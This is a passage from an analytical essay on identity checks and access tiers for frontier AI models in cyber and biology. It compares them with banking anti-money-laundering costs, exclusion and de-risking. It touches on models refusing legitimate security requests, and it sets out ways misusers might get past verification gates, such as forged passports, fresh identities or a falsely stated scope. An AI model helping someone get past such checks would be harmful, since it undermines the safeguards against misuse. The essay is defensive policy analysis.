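Some existing duties may come closer. *LLM Compliance*, by Socure, which sells identity verification, lists US export-control directives on access to frontier models and sanctions among the rules that already affect AI companies. Sanctions can apply when an unverified user turns out to be a restricted person. Both give a company a legal reason to find out who its users are and where they come from, but neither is a duty to check whether a user is really a penetration tester.

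Feldman and colleagues suggest ways to add legal force without a new law. US agencies that fund biology could make universities vet their researchers' access to AI tools as a condition of grants, and a federal standards body could write common technical rules for hosts. For the riskiest models, they would consider having the government vet researchers directly, though they expect this to be the hardest to carry out. Grant conditions would be much easier, but they would not bind AI companies or private laboratories that take no federal money.

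## What verification costs and who pays

Checking users would cost money, and estimates of what banks spend on similar work vary enormously. In a passage that Marginal Revolution quotes, Pol puts the worldwide cost of complying with anti-money-laundering rules at more than $300 billion a year, plus about $8 billion in penalties.

LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software, has published lower estimates of the cost of financial crime compliance. An early survey of 898 people produced a worldwide total of $180.9 billion, according to CPO Magazine's *Global Cost of Financial Crime Compliance Over $180 Billion, Report Reveals*. LexisNexis Risk Solutions (2023) later raised that total to $206.1 billion. Its total for the United States and Canada was $61 billion, according to InvestmentNews' *Financial crime compliance costs reach $61B for financial institutions* (2024).

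US government estimates are far lower. In April 2026, FinCEN estimated that federally supervised banks and credit unions spend between $3.7 billion and $5.4 billion a year on compliance programmes. It puts the cost of reporting and record-keeping for all businesses covered by the rules at over $6 billion.

| Source | Who is covered | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Pol | Banks and other businesses worldwide | Over $300 billion |
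| LexisNexis (vendor) | Financial institutions worldwide | $206.1 billion |
| LexisNexis (vendor) | Financial institutions in the US and Canada | $61 billion |
| FinCEN | Federally supervised US banks and credit unions | $3.7–5.4 billion |

The gap matters for Pol's claim that the rules cost a hundred times what they recover. The United States makes up about a quarter of the world's economy, so if other countries spent in proportion to FinCEN's $6 billion, the world total would be roughly $25 billion and the ratio would fall to about 8 to 1.

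### Why the estimates differ

GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) has the most detailed figures, itemizing the 2018 compliance costs of 11 US banks and credit unions. The totals ran from about $14,000 at a small credit union to about $21 million at a very large bank. They include staff time, software and outside contractors, but not office space, wear on computers, fines or the cost of checking sanctions lists.

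One bank told GAO that its anti-money-laundering department had a budget of about $13 million. GAO estimated the bank's costs at $15 million because it included the time that tellers and branch managers spent on the rules.

LexisNexis Risk Solutions (2024) counts more kinds of work, and its British total of £38.3 billion covers fighting fraud as well as other financial crime. Banks would do much of this work without any anti-money-laundering law, since they lose money when a fraudster opens an account or a borrower gives a false name. The published totals don't subtract what banks would have spent anyway, so they don't measure the cost of the law alone.

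A survey designed by FinCEN might help. It asks non-bank firms about costs that overlap with other obligations (Grugan's *Deregulation on the horizon for non-bank financial institutions*) and separately about voluntary work against crime (American Banker's *Fincen seeks comment on costs of nonbank AML compliance*). But the first round will reach only money services businesses, such as money transmitters and cheque cashers, through their trade associations (Orrick's *Treasury requests comment on proposed voluntary survey of BSA/AML compliance costs* (2026)). Answering is voluntary, so firms with high costs may be the most likely to reply. The same bias may affect a survey by the American Fintech Council, a trade group, in which nearly 40 percent of firms put their compliance staff costs above $1 million a year.

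Scaling up from a sample probably explains more of the gap than definitions do. Oxford Economics' *The True Cost of Compliance* (2024) extrapolates its British total from a survey of 254 senior compliance executives. This kind of work can produce odd country totals. LexisNexis put 2020 spending at $57.1 billion in Germany, $39.8 billion in Britain and $35.2 billion in the United States, according to Law360's *US Financial Crime Compliance Costs Surged In 2020*. The US economy was about eight times the size of Britain's, so British firms would have been spending nine times as much relative to GDP. Britain's financial sector is large, but not large enough to explain that difference, and Germany's figure is even harder to explain.

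The figures for individual firms agree much better. GAO cites a 2018 LexisNexis survey in which US institutions with at least $10 billion in assets spent an average of $14.1 million, close to the $15 million and $21 million GAO found at the two largest banks it studied. About 2,500 institutions would have to spend that average to reach $35.2 billion. The United States had only about 150 banks with at least $10 billion in assets, though LexisNexis also surveyed insurers and investment firms.

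The true cost for US banks is probably above FinCEN's range and well below $61 billion. FinCEN extrapolated from GAO's 11 banks and a survey of community banks, but the largest banks spend far more. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, banks with at least $500 billion in assets reported a median of $600 million a year. Four banks spending that much would spend $2.4 billion, almost half of FinCEN's upper estimate. The lower estimate also appears to come from multiplying the median bank's cost, $414,300, by about 9,000 institutions, which understates the total when a few very large banks account for much of the spending. FinCEN itself says reliable public data are scarce.

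Compliance budgets leave out some costs. Fracassi and colleagues found that stronger rules reduced trade between countries by 4 percent on average but raised foreign direct investment by 8 percent. Either effect could be larger than what banks spend on compliance staff.

### Why small banks pay proportionately more

Compliance made up about 2 percent of operating expenses at the three smallest institutions GAO studied and about 0.6 percent at the three largest. GAO's sample of eleven institutions is too small to represent thousands, but other studies show the same pattern. In the 2018 LexisNexis survey, smaller firms spent 0.06 to 0.83 percent of their assets on compliance, and the largest spent 0.01 to 0.08 percent.

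The cost of checking each new customer doesn't seem to be the reason. The check cost an average of $15 per account, but the two smallest credit unions paid only $7 and $8, while the largest bank paid $44. To prepare for the beneficial-owner rule, one small credit union spent under $100 and opened a single company account that year. A very large bank spent $3.7 million and opened more than 36,000, which also comes to about $100 each.

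Fixed costs are a heavier burden on small banks. For example, all but the two largest banks hired an outside auditor to test their programme, paying about $14,000 on average.

Customer due diligence, including continuing checks on existing customers, made up 29 percent of the average bank's compliance costs. Reporting made up another 28 percent, and most of the work on suspicious activity was monitoring and investigation. An AI company that budgets only for checking applicants would leave out most of the compliance work that banks pay for.

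### An estimate for AI companies

Wybitul puts a one-time identity check at under $2 per user through a commercial service. Nobody appears to have published the cost of a role review. A reasonable assumption is three hours of staff time at $100 an hour, or $300, to look up credentials, read documents and write to the applicant. That is 20 times the average bank's cost per new account, but a bank doesn't have to assess professional competence, such as whether an applicant is a capable penetration tester.

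Suppose a company checks the identity of 100,000 users and also reviews the roles of 10,000 of them:

100,000 × $2 = $200,000

10,000 × $300 = $3,000,000

Role reviews account for 94 percent of the $3.2 million total. Doubling the price of identity checks would add $200,000, while doubling the length of each role review from three hours to six would add $3 million.

The company also has to renew approvals, hear appeals and monitor users. The table is based on the assumptions that a renewal takes half as long as a first review, that 1,000 applicants appeal in the first year and 500 in each later year, and that each appeal takes six hours. As in the earlier hypothetical, the system flags 2 percent of users a month, and each flag takes half an hour to review. For simplicity, the table includes no new users after the first year.

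| Item | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | $0.2 million | None |
| Role reviews and renewals | $3.0 million | $1.5 million |
| Appeals | $0.6 million | $0.3 million |
| Monitoring | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Total | $5.0 million | $3.0 million |

Over three years the company spends $11 million, and less than 2 percent of that goes to identity checks. The flag rate now matters as much as the time per role review. If the monitors flagged 10 percent of users a month, monitoring would cost $6 million a year and the first-year total would be $9.8 million. These figures leave out the cost of building the monitors and storing the logs, so the real total would be higher.

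A user who needs only the identity check costs the company about $14 in the first year, including monitoring. A user who also needs a role review costs about $374. A $20-a-month subscription brings in $240 a year, which is less than the role review costs. Spread over a team of 75, the same review costs about $5 per person. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to ask individuals for little proof of their role and to keep the strongest tiers for organisations.

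Small developers would have the same trouble with fixed costs as small banks. A company with 5,000 verified users would have about 600 hours of flags to review each year, which would cost $60,000, or $12 per user. But if it holds suspicious answers until a person has reviewed them, it needs a reviewer on duty day and night. That takes 8,760 hours a year and costs $876,000, or about $175 per user.

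### What users pay

A five-minute identity check takes about $4 of a user's time if that time is worth $50 an hour, which is twice what the company pays for the check. If 100,000 users each need a $30 hardware key, they spend $3 million in total, 15 times what the company pays for their identity checks, and many would be wise to buy a spare key as well.

A role review requires more. For the two-person firm described earlier, a second security certificate would probably take weeks of study. None of this appears in the AI company's budget. When an institution such as a university vouches for its researchers, as Feldman and colleagues propose, it also takes on much of the cost of reviewing them.

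Waiting could easily be the largest cost. Suppose access would save a penetration tester one hour a day, worth $100. A two-week wait, Anthropic's target for Red Team applications, would then cost $1,000 per tester over ten working days, more than three times the price of the review. For a team of 75, it would cost $75,000. A company that saves money by hiring too few reviewers therefore costs its applicants much more than it saves.

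Some users may leave rather than verify their identity. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* predicts frustration and lost customers, and suggests that some people will move to services without ID checks or run their own models. It also predicts that Anthropic will have to defend the fairness of its appeals. These are a consultancy's predictions, not measurements, but switching to unmonitored models would reduce safety as well as revenue.

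### When identity documents leak

A user who hands over a passport also takes on a risk that lasts for years, because if the data is stolen, they can't change their date of birth or face as they would a password.

In October 2025 the chat platform Discord announced that intruders had compromised a company that handled its customer support. Photos of government IDs belonging to about 70,000 users may have been exposed. The users had submitted them to appeal decisions about their age. Appeals are a likely weak point for AI companies too, because the hardest cases require extra documents and human review.

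A few months earlier, intruders accessed about 72,000 images held by Tea, an app on which women share warnings about men they date. About 13,000 were selfies and photo IDs that women had submitted to verify their accounts. The images were in an old storage system. Tea said it had kept them to meet law enforcement requirements related to cyberbullying, which meant that files that could help the police trace a user could also be stolen.

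Anthropic tries to limit this risk by leaving the ID images with Persona. According to Anthropic, Persona encrypts the data, may use it only to verify users and improve its fraud prevention, and must delete it within limits that Anthropic and the law set. Anthropic can still view records through Persona's platform, for example to decide an appeal. The arrangement protects users if someone breaks into Anthropic, but it makes Persona a more attractive target, especially because OpenAI uses it too.

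A leak from a vetted tier could do more harm than either of these breaches. A foreign intelligence service that obtained a list of people with access to offensive hacking tools or advanced pathogen models would know whom to bribe, threaten or hack. The logs may be more revealing than the passports, because they connect a named person to everything they asked. Wybitul acknowledges the risks of surveillance and leaks, and recommends clear privacy policies and logging tools that protect users' privacy.

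The cheapest precaution is to delete the images soon after the check and keep only the name, address and result. Investigators would still know whom to look for, unless the applicant had used a forged document. In that case, the selfie might be the only record of the applicant's real face.

### Proving a fact without giving a name

A cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof offers a more thorough solution. A trusted issuer, such as a government or a professional body, checks a person once and gives them a digitally signed credential containing several facts. When a service needs to know one of those facts, the person's phone sends a mathematical proof that the credential contains it and that the signature is genuine. The service can confirm that a user is a certified penetration tester, for example, without learning anything else from the credential or holding a copy of a passport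 that could leak.

On its own, such a proof would let a banned user come back as a new anonymous tester. The credential can prevent this by including a secret number, s, that never leaves the phone. The phone combines it with the name of the service to produce a pseudonym:

pseudonym = H(s, service name)

Here H is a hash function, a calculation that is easy to perform but practically impossible to reverse. The phone also proves that it used the secret in the credential. A person therefore always has the same pseudonym at one company, so the company can limit them to one account and make a ban last, provided the issuer gives each person only one secret. They have a different pseudonym at another company, and the two companies can't link the pseudonyms.

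This preserves half of what Redwood Research wanted from a passport check. Banned users can't easily return, but the FBI gets a pseudonym instead of a name. Investigators might still find the person through a payment card, an IP address or the content of their requests, as Anthropic did with the laboratories that copied Claude, but a careful attacker would leave fewer of those clues. Companies also couldn't share a useful list of banned pseudonyms, and someone who lent out a credential would have less reason to fear the police.

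| Method | What a thief could take from the company | Does a ban last? | Can police get a name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the ID images | Documents, faces and names | Yes, unless the user borrows another identity | Yes |
| Delete the images, keep the name | Names and addresses | Yes, with the same exception | Yes |
| Anonymous credential with a pseudonym | Pseudonyms and request logs | Yes, with the same exception | Not from the credential |
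| Pseudonym with the name in escrow | Pseudonyms, logs and encrypted names | Yes, with the same exception | Yes, if the key holder agrees |

In the escrow version, the user also supplies their name in encrypted form, and an independent body holds the key. That body decrypts the name only under agreed conditions, such as a court order. This restores most of the traceability, but users have to trust the key holder, and a thief who got both the key and the company's records could identify every user. Decryption could also take too long when a bioweapon project is suspected, unless someone could approve requests at any hour.

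Anonymous credentials make most sense for lower tiers, where the main aim is to limit each person to one account. In biology, where a quick arrest might prevent a catastrophe, not knowing a user's name would be a much more serious drawback. The choice is mostly theoretical for now. Some mobile driving licences already let people show one fact without revealing the others, but Anthropic accepts only physical documents.

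## Legitimate users who are shut out

The sixth premise of the argument for access tiers is that the burden on legitimate users is tolerable. That burden includes money and waiting time, but some legitimate users can't get access at all. For example, an honest person whose only identification is on their phone can't pass Anthropic's identity check.

Some legitimate users lack the document that the check requires. Others have the document, but the software rejects them anyway. Providers may also turn away people with valid documents because they belong to a group that is expensive or risky to serve. These problems need different remedies. Better software won't help someone who has no passport, and a self-employed penetration tester who has one still can't enter a tier that admits only organisations.

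### People without documents

More than 800 million people, about one in ten, have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*. That is down from just over a billion in 2017. More than half of the 800 million are children whose births nobody registered, so the total greatly overstates the problem for access tiers.

In low- and middle-income countries, 95 percent of adults have ID, according to the World Bank's *The Global Findex Database 2025* (2025). Most of those without it live in sub-Saharan Africa, where around 80 percent of adults have ID and women in some countries are much less likely than men to have it. In Niger, 43 percent of women have ID, compared with 63 percent of men. In the countries with the lowest coverage, people without ID mostly blame the cost, the distance to a registration office, or the lack of other papers they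 need to apply, such as a birth certificate.

About 41 percent of adults without ID say they can't buy a SIM card. Some of these people therefore couldn't pass the phone check that many online services require to open an account.

Missing documents keep some people out of banking, but they are seldom the main obstacle. About 1.3 billion adults have no account, and in most regions the reason they give most often is lack of money. About a third of Indian adults without an account named missing documents. In sub-Saharan Africa, where the survey mostly asked about mobile money, documents came second to lack of money and ahead of distance, which 28 percent named. Elsewhere the World Bank gives a figure of only 15 percent for documents in that region, but this may be a share of all adults there, 42 percent of whom have no account.

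Identity rules also haven't stopped financial accounts from spreading. The share of adults worldwide with an account rose by 28 percentage points between 2011 and 2024, to 79 percent. This supports the case for access tiers, since it suggests that a checking system can grow to cover most people.

Working virologists and penetration testers are much more likely to have ID than the average adult in Niger, so the details of the check matter more for them than the global gap in ID ownership. Anthropic rejects phone-based IDs, temporary paper IDs and damaged documents. A researcher with a temporary paper replacement for a lost passport would have to wait for the permanent one. A refugee scientist whose only papers are temporary might wait for years.

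Accepting mobile IDs as well would help some of these people, but requiring them would be a mistake because 2.9 billion people have no digital ID they can use for online transactions.

### People who fail the check

The best public evidence on wrongful rejections comes from the US General Services Administration (GSA). *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five commercial products with 3,991 people. Each person photographed an ID card and took a selfie, much as applicants do for an AI tier. Every rejection was an error because all the participants were genuine.

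The study uses animal names to conceal the products' identities. To judge whether a product treated groups equally, the researchers resampled their data 1,000 times and measured how much the groups' error rates varied by chance. They used this to set a margin around each product's average error rate, and called a product inequitable if any group's rate fell outside it.

| Product | Genuine users rejected | Range counted as equitable | Groups outside the range |
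|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0–15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4–22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7–19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants, rejected less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3–21.3% | Black participants and those with the darkest skin, rejected more often |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9–61.3% | None |

"Equitable" is a weaker verdict than it sounds, because Badger could have rejected one group three times as often as another and still passed. The margins are wide partly because some groups were small; the darkest-skinned had only 576 people. Fatima and colleagues note that three other products came close to the upper limit for that group. One product clearly had a problem with dark skin, and the study was too small to rule out the same problem in most of the others.

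The study's rejection rates may be too low, because it left out people who gave up partway through. But they overstate how many users an AI tier would shut out, because participants never learned whether they had passed and so couldn't try again, whereas Anthropic allows several attempts. At the best product's rejection rate of 10.5 percent, only about 0.1 percent of genuine users would fail three times in a row if each attempt were independent (0.105^3). But a worn card or a camera that handles dark skin badly will cause the same failure each time. If half of the first failures were of this kind, about 5 percent of genuine users would still be locked out.

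More recent tests by the US Department of Homeland Security examined the steps separately and found that checking the document was the weak one. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that four of seven systems rejected too many genuine documents to meet the department's minimum standard, and one rejected more than 97 percent. The system that rejected the fewest genuine documents, 0.6 percent, accepted 13.8 percent of the fakes. The genuine documents came from Maryland and California, and software sold in the United States has probably been trained on fewer foreign documents, such as Ghanaian passports.

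Matching the selfie to the document went much better. Ten of 16 systems met the minimum standards, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, and one of the best wrongly rejected fewer than one in 1,000 genuine users. Most systems had similarly low error rates for every group. For a couple of vendors, differences between groups arose when the software cropped the face from the ID photo, a problem that seems fixable.

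The New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Identity Check Bias Evaluation Test Report* also found consistent results across groups, with the software recognising every genuine live selfie from 148 volunteers. This is encouraging, but if each volunteer counts once, a true failure rate of 2 percent would still produce a perfect score about one time in 20. For a group of 30 people within the sample, even a 10 percent failure rate could also go unnoticed.

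Anthropic and OpenAI both rely on Persona, but none of these results show how well it performs. Nextgov's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) lists six vendors that the GSA planned to use, and Persona isn't among them. The results do show that the choice of vendor matters a lot. Of 100,000 genuine applicants, Marmot would reject 10,500 on the first try and Hedgehog would reject 53,100.

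### Customers who aren't worth checking

De-risking shuts out people whose documents are in order, and it is easiest to see in dealings between banks. A bank in a small country usually sends money abroad through a larger foreign bank, called a correspondent. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice, von Peter and Boar, 2020) found that the number of active correspondents fell by about 20 percent between 2011 and 2018, even as the value of payments grew. The decline was steeper in countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit money.

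Charities have similar trouble. *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (Eckert, Guinane and Hall, 2017) found that about two-thirds of American non-profits that work abroad reported problems with their banks. Delayed transfers were the most common complaint, and only about 6 percent had lost an account, so a count of closures would miss most of these problems.

Closing one account can also hurt people who never dealt with the bank. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the accounts of many British money-transfer firms, including Dahabshiil, the largest serving Somalia. Somali families in Britain used it to support relatives in Somalia, which had almost no banks. A court temporarily stopped Barclays from closing Dahabshiil's account.

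The US Treasury concluded in a 2023 strategy that profit was the main factor in banks' decisions to shut out customers. It found that the most affected groups were smaller money-transfer firms, charities in dangerous places, and foreign banks that send few payments. An honest customer from one of these groups brings in little revenue and takes a lot of checking.

A simple model shows why a bank would refuse such a customer. The bank gains by accepting a customer only if

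r > c + pF

where r is the revenue from the account, c is the cost of checking and monitoring it, p is the chance that the customer turns out to be a criminal, and F is what the bank would then lose. Suppose a charity's account earns the bank $2,000 a year and costs $1,500 to monitor, and there is a one in 1,000 chance of a $1 million penalty. The bank expects to lose $500 a year, so it refuses.

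When a bank decides whether to accept a customer, it doesn't count the benefit to the customer. An account might be worth $50,000 a year to a charity, and 999 out of 1,000 such charities might be honest, but the bank's decision would be the same. Regulators punish banks for admitting criminals but rarely for refusing honest people.

Since 2023, US policy has focused more on banks that refuse customers for reasons other than cost. An August 2025 executive order directed regulators to act against banks that drop customers because of their political or religious views or their lawful business. The order does little for a charity that a bank drops because monitoring it costs more than the bank earns from it.

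### Whether AI providers have the same incentive

AI companies have a smaller F than banks because they don't have a bank's legal duties, but it isn't zero. They therefore still have a reason to refuse people, though apparently a much weaker one. When the US government suspended access to Fable 5 in June, Anthropic temporarily lost a product worldwide. A serious attack traced to a verified user could cause a company far greater losses.

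A bank that refuses a customer loses the whole account, but an AI company that refuses someone a higher tier usually keeps them as an ordinary subscriber, so r is only the extra revenue from that tier. For a self-employed tester, this may be close to nothing, while the role review and a year's monitoring would cost about $374 on the earlier assumptions. The company may therefore have as much reason as a bank to refuse such a customer the higher tier, even without the threat of a fine.

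A large customer, such as a team of 75, may spend heavily and needs only one organisational review. When reviewers are scarce, as they seem to be for Anthropic's Red Team tier, a company would be tempted to review such teams first. There is no evidence that Anthropic does this. It also has a special route for small testing firms, which a company interested only in big contracts might not have created.

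### Who the published rules leave out

Individuals are the most clearly excluded group, since they can apply only for Anthropic's Defense Access or OpenAI's Blue tier. Defense Access covers much of an independent bug hunter's work, but an expert who works alone could not get into the tier for developing exploits, whatever evidence they provided.

Excluding people who work outside an organisation resembles de-risking, because it shuts out a whole category instead of assessing each person. The rule is reasonable in that an organisation can supervise its staff and has assets and a reputation to lose. But some of the people who find serious flaws work alone, and the rule treats a famous researcher with 20 years of published work the same as someone who took up hacking last month.

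Individuals also have to pay, which is awkward for volunteers who maintain open-source software. On Anthropic's Pro plan, a verified user can reach the Mythos models only by buying usage credits on top of the subscription. Under OpenAI's security rules, enrolment turns off passwords, texted codes and ordinary email recovery, so someone who loses their keys and recovery codes may never get the account back.

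Location can rule people out completely. Anthropic's listed reasons for banning users after verification include opening an account from an unsupported location. A security researcher in Shanghai with valid documents could still have no legitimate way to get access.

In biology, the obstacle is the need for a sponsor. Under OpenAI's academic plan for GPT-Rosalind, a junior researcher at an American university can't get access independently if the head of their laboratory isn't interested. Approval for one laboratory doesn't extend to others at the same university, and the plan doesn't include the API, which researchers would need to build the model into their own software.

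A laboratory in Nairobi can't get access unless its university has an agreement with OpenAI, even if the head of the laboratory has stronger credentials than an American scientist on the academic plan. The commercial terms are probably a bigger obstacle for such scientists than passport checks.

There is very little first-hand evidence of how many people these rules affect. Nobody appears to have surveyed independent researchers, small laboratories or scientists in poorer countries about the tiers. Even if the companies published their rejection figures, the figures would miss many of these people, because someone who reads that only organisations may apply will not submit an application.

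Safeguards may still block permitted work after a user passes the checks. Anthropic warns approved users that this can happen while it refines its safeguards, and OpenAI says it can happen even with Red access.

### Whether a tier takes anything away

Supporters can reply, as Wybitul does, that a tier leaves nobody worse off because it only gives verified users access to what the model already refused to everyone. That is true only while the company leaves its general safeguards unchanged.

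Suppose a model used to answer 700 out of 1,000 legitimate security requests for anyone. After the company introduces a tier, verified users get 950 answers and everyone else gets 600. Verified users gain 250 and the others lose 100. If s is the share of legitimate users who can verify, legitimate users as a whole gain only when

250s > 100(1 − s)

or when s is above about 29 percent. A tier that most professionals can enter passes this test easily, but one that admits mainly large organisations might not. Even when the total goes up, the people who are shut out are worse off than they were.

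To show whether ordinary users could do more with earlier models, a company could send the same harmless requests to each new model from an unverified account and publish the results. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have done so. OpenAI's August comparison shows only the gap between tiers at one moment.

OpenAI's list of models is somewhat concerning because Blue doesn't cover the newest ones, so verified individuals who use them face the same safeguards as unverified users. OpenAI says it is working on extending reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra to Blue users, so the gap may be temporary. But if each new generation starts this way, verified individuals will always have better access to older models than to the newest ones.

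In October, Anthropic replaced the single level of access in its Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. Individuals lost access to some capabilities only if the old level allowed more than Defense Access does.

People can also fall behind without losing any access. Suppose a penetration test takes a lone tester five days, and a rival firm with Red access does it in two. The firm can charge less than half as much, so the tester loses clients even though their own tools work as well as ever. As models improve, the same refusal becomes a bigger disadvantage, even if an AI company never tightens its safeguards.

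### Remedies tried in finance

Banks have reduced exclusion partly by asking for less proof of identity when an account carries less risk. In India, someone without official ID can open a "small account" with a photograph and a signature made in front of a bank officer. The account can hold no more than 50,000 rupees, and withdrawals can't exceed 10,000 rupees a month, so it is of little use to a money launderer. The customer has a year to apply for official ID.

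AI companies could copy the idea for routine cyber defence, for instance by letting people with unusual identity documents analyse malware under a low monthly limit. It would be much riskier in biology because an attacker may need only a few answers about a pathogen, whereas a cap on money limits the harm fairly directly.

Another remedy is to let someone vouch for the applicant. *Digital Identity Guidelines Rev 4*, the latest version from the US standards agency NIST, includes an "applicant reference", a person who confirms parts of an applicant's identity. It also requires identity services to have a procedure for exceptions, but they can choose which one.

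For AI tiers, a professional society could vouch for a lone tester, or a well-known laboratory for a smaller partner abroad. But sponsors would have the same incentive as banks to turn people away, because they would be blamed if the person misused a model and get little credit if the person did good work. OpenAI already makes biology customers cover some third-party claims, and a university lawyer asked to accept such terms for an outsider would probably refuse. Sponsors would be more willing if they were liable only for vouching carelessly, though the scheme would still favour well-connected people.

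Appeals are the obvious way to correct software errors. Anthropic lets people who have used up their verification attempts contact it through a form, and its appeal form for banned accounts works only when the user is logged in. If 5 percent of 100,000 applicants still failed after several tries, and a person spent half an hour on each case at $100 an hour, the reviews would cost $250,000, more than the $200,000 for the checks themselves but far less than the estimated $3 million for role reviews.

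A cheaper first step would be to offer a second product to anyone the first one rejects. If their errors were independent, Marmot and Wombat would both reject only about 1.5 percent of genuine users. The real figure would be higher, since a damaged card can cause both to reject the same person. Offering a second product would also give forgers another chance, so the company would have to make sure both products were good at spotting fakes.

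An appeal is of limited use to people who don't know why they were refused. European Union law gives legal residents, including asylum seekers and people with no fixed address, a right to a basic bank account. A bank that rejects an application must normally give the specific reason in writing, unless doing so would undermine national security or the fight against money laundering.

AI companies could make a similar distinction. They could tell applicants that a certificate has expired or that the name on it doesn't match, which wouldn't help an attacker, but not explain which pattern of requests made a reviewer suspicious, since that could teach an attacker to avoid it. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again with stronger evidence, and OpenAI directs people with questions about a GPT-Rosalind decision to the notice they received, but neither company promises in its published rules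 to give a specific reason.

These remedies don't help people whom the eligibility rules exclude from the start. To admit a lone expert, the company would have to open the higher tier to individuals. It could perhaps ask for the evidence it already accepts from small firms, such as a recent CVE credit, and use stricter monitoring in place of an employer's supervision. Reviewing each applicant would probably cost more than the subscription brings in, so the company would have to charge for the review, find a sponsor to pay for it, or accept the loss.

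## How far the financial evidence applies to AI access

Identity checks are worthwhile if the misuse they stop outweighs the burden they put on honest users. Banks have by far the longest record of using them, but that record is a useful guide only where laundering money resembles misusing a model.

### Six differences between money and models

Banks face an enormous number of misusers because almost every crime committed for profit produces money to launder. AI-assisted fraud could attract similar numbers, but far fewer people want to make a pathogen. A biology programme can therefore examine each applicant much more closely than a bank examines a new customer. At the admission stage, AI companies should do better than banks in biology and about as well in fraud. However, because so few biology users will be misusers, nearly every alarm about a verified user there will be false.

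Launderers also have to use banks repeatedly. A drug dealer earns money every week, and each deposit gives the bank another chance to notice. A fraudster who uses a model to write to victims every day gives the AI company similar chances. But someone who wants one working exploit may need only a single request to a model that works on its own for days. AI companies will probably catch such users less often than banks catch launderers, and this disadvantage will grow as models do more per request.

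AI companies are less able than banks to limit the harm once misuse has occurred. Authorities can freeze stolen money if they act quickly, but nobody can take back an explanation after a user has received it. Harm from code can be partly contained, because an exploit stops working on a computer once the owner installs a fix for the flaw. Biological designs still need laboratory testing, which leaves some time to intervene.

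AI companies can see more than banks because they can read the request, and they can also build some safeguards into the product, which banks can't do with money. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope that researchers set. This should help prevent the model from accessing the wrong network by mistake. It helps less when a user lies about the scope and includes a hospital's network in it.

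A money launderer rejected by one bank can try thousands of others. Only a few companies offer the strongest hosted models, so someone trying to misuse AI should find it harder to shop around. That advantage disappears if an open-weight model is good enough for the job, because anyone can download one and run it without an identity check. Banking has no close equivalent. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on Chinese AI and US national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release capable systems with open weights.

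Finally, the law requires banks to check their customers, while AI companies do it by choice and can stop, so AI checks should be less reliable. The difference may be smaller than it looks, though, because in the shell-company experiments the rules worked best where regulators audited the firms. A legal duty might not improve much on a company's own rules if nobody checks compliance.

### Frequent harms and single disasters

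How good a gate has to be depends on the kind of harm. In routine cyber fraud, the harm grows with the number of scams, so even a gate that misses some misuse is useful. A gate that stops 60 percent of the misuse would cut $100 million in losses to about $40 million. This assumes that the people it stops give up, and that they would have done as much damage, on average, as the people it misses. If half of the people it stops switch to another model that serves them equally well, losses fall by only 30 percent.

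The result is very different when a single success would be catastrophic. Suppose 20 independent groups each try to get a model's help with a pathogen, and the gate stops each one with 95 percent probability. The chance that at least one gets in is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

or 64 percent. With only one group, it would be 5 percent. To keep the chance at 5 percent with 20 groups, the gate would have to stop each of them 99.74 percent of the time.

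A group with access still has to get useful answers past the monitors and then do the laboratory work. Suppose one in ten groups with access would succeed. If all 20 groups had access, the chance of a pandemic would be 88 percent (1 − 0.9^20). With the gate, it would be 9.5 percent (1 − 0.995^20), which is much lower but still not safe.

The groups might not be independent. Suppose they all use the same type of forged passport, and there is a 5 percent chance that the checking software accepts it. Each group still has a 5 percent chance of getting in, but either all of them get in or none does. The chance of at least one success is therefore 5 percent instead of 64 percent. If one success is enough for a catastrophe, shared weaknesses are less dangerous than separate ones, as long as each group's chance stays the same.

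The average number of groups admitted may rise, because criminals sell methods that work. If the groups start out independent but the first to get in sells its method to all the others, the average rises from one to almost 13. The chance that at least one gets in is still 64 percent.

Repeated attempts raise the chance that someone gets in. If one group tries 20 times, with an independent 5 percent chance each time, it has a 64 percent chance of getting in, the same as the chance that at least one of 20 groups gets in when each tries once. If 20 groups try five times each, the chance rises to 99.4 percent. The same calculation made Redwood Research's monitoring plan look strong, because a monitor needs to catch only one of 100 attempts, but here it favours the attacker because a gate has to stop all of them.

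A rejected applicant who reapplies with the same bad passport will probably fail again, but one who returns with a new passport or a new company could get through if nobody connects the two applications. An AI company could compare each applicant's face, device and payment card with those of people it has rejected. This would require keeping records of rejected applicants, including their faces, which conflicts with deleting ID images quickly. Anthropic's seven-day wait before reapplying is reasonable for an honest firm with weak paperwork, but a suspected forger should face a much longer ban.

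### How far open models lag behind

These calculations mostly assume that people who fail the check can't get similar capabilities elsewhere. This is the fifth premise of the argument for access tiers, and researchers have measured fairly often whether it holds for hacking.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tests of particular hacking skills, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks against company networks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it used fewer tests. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months between open-weight and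 closed models.

CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, likewise found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. Z.ai then released GLM-5.3 in August. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that it scores about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Barry used an index from the research organisation Epoch AI that differs from AISI's tests, so the gap hasn't necessarily grown. Epoch AI puts the average gap in general ability since January 2026 at four months.

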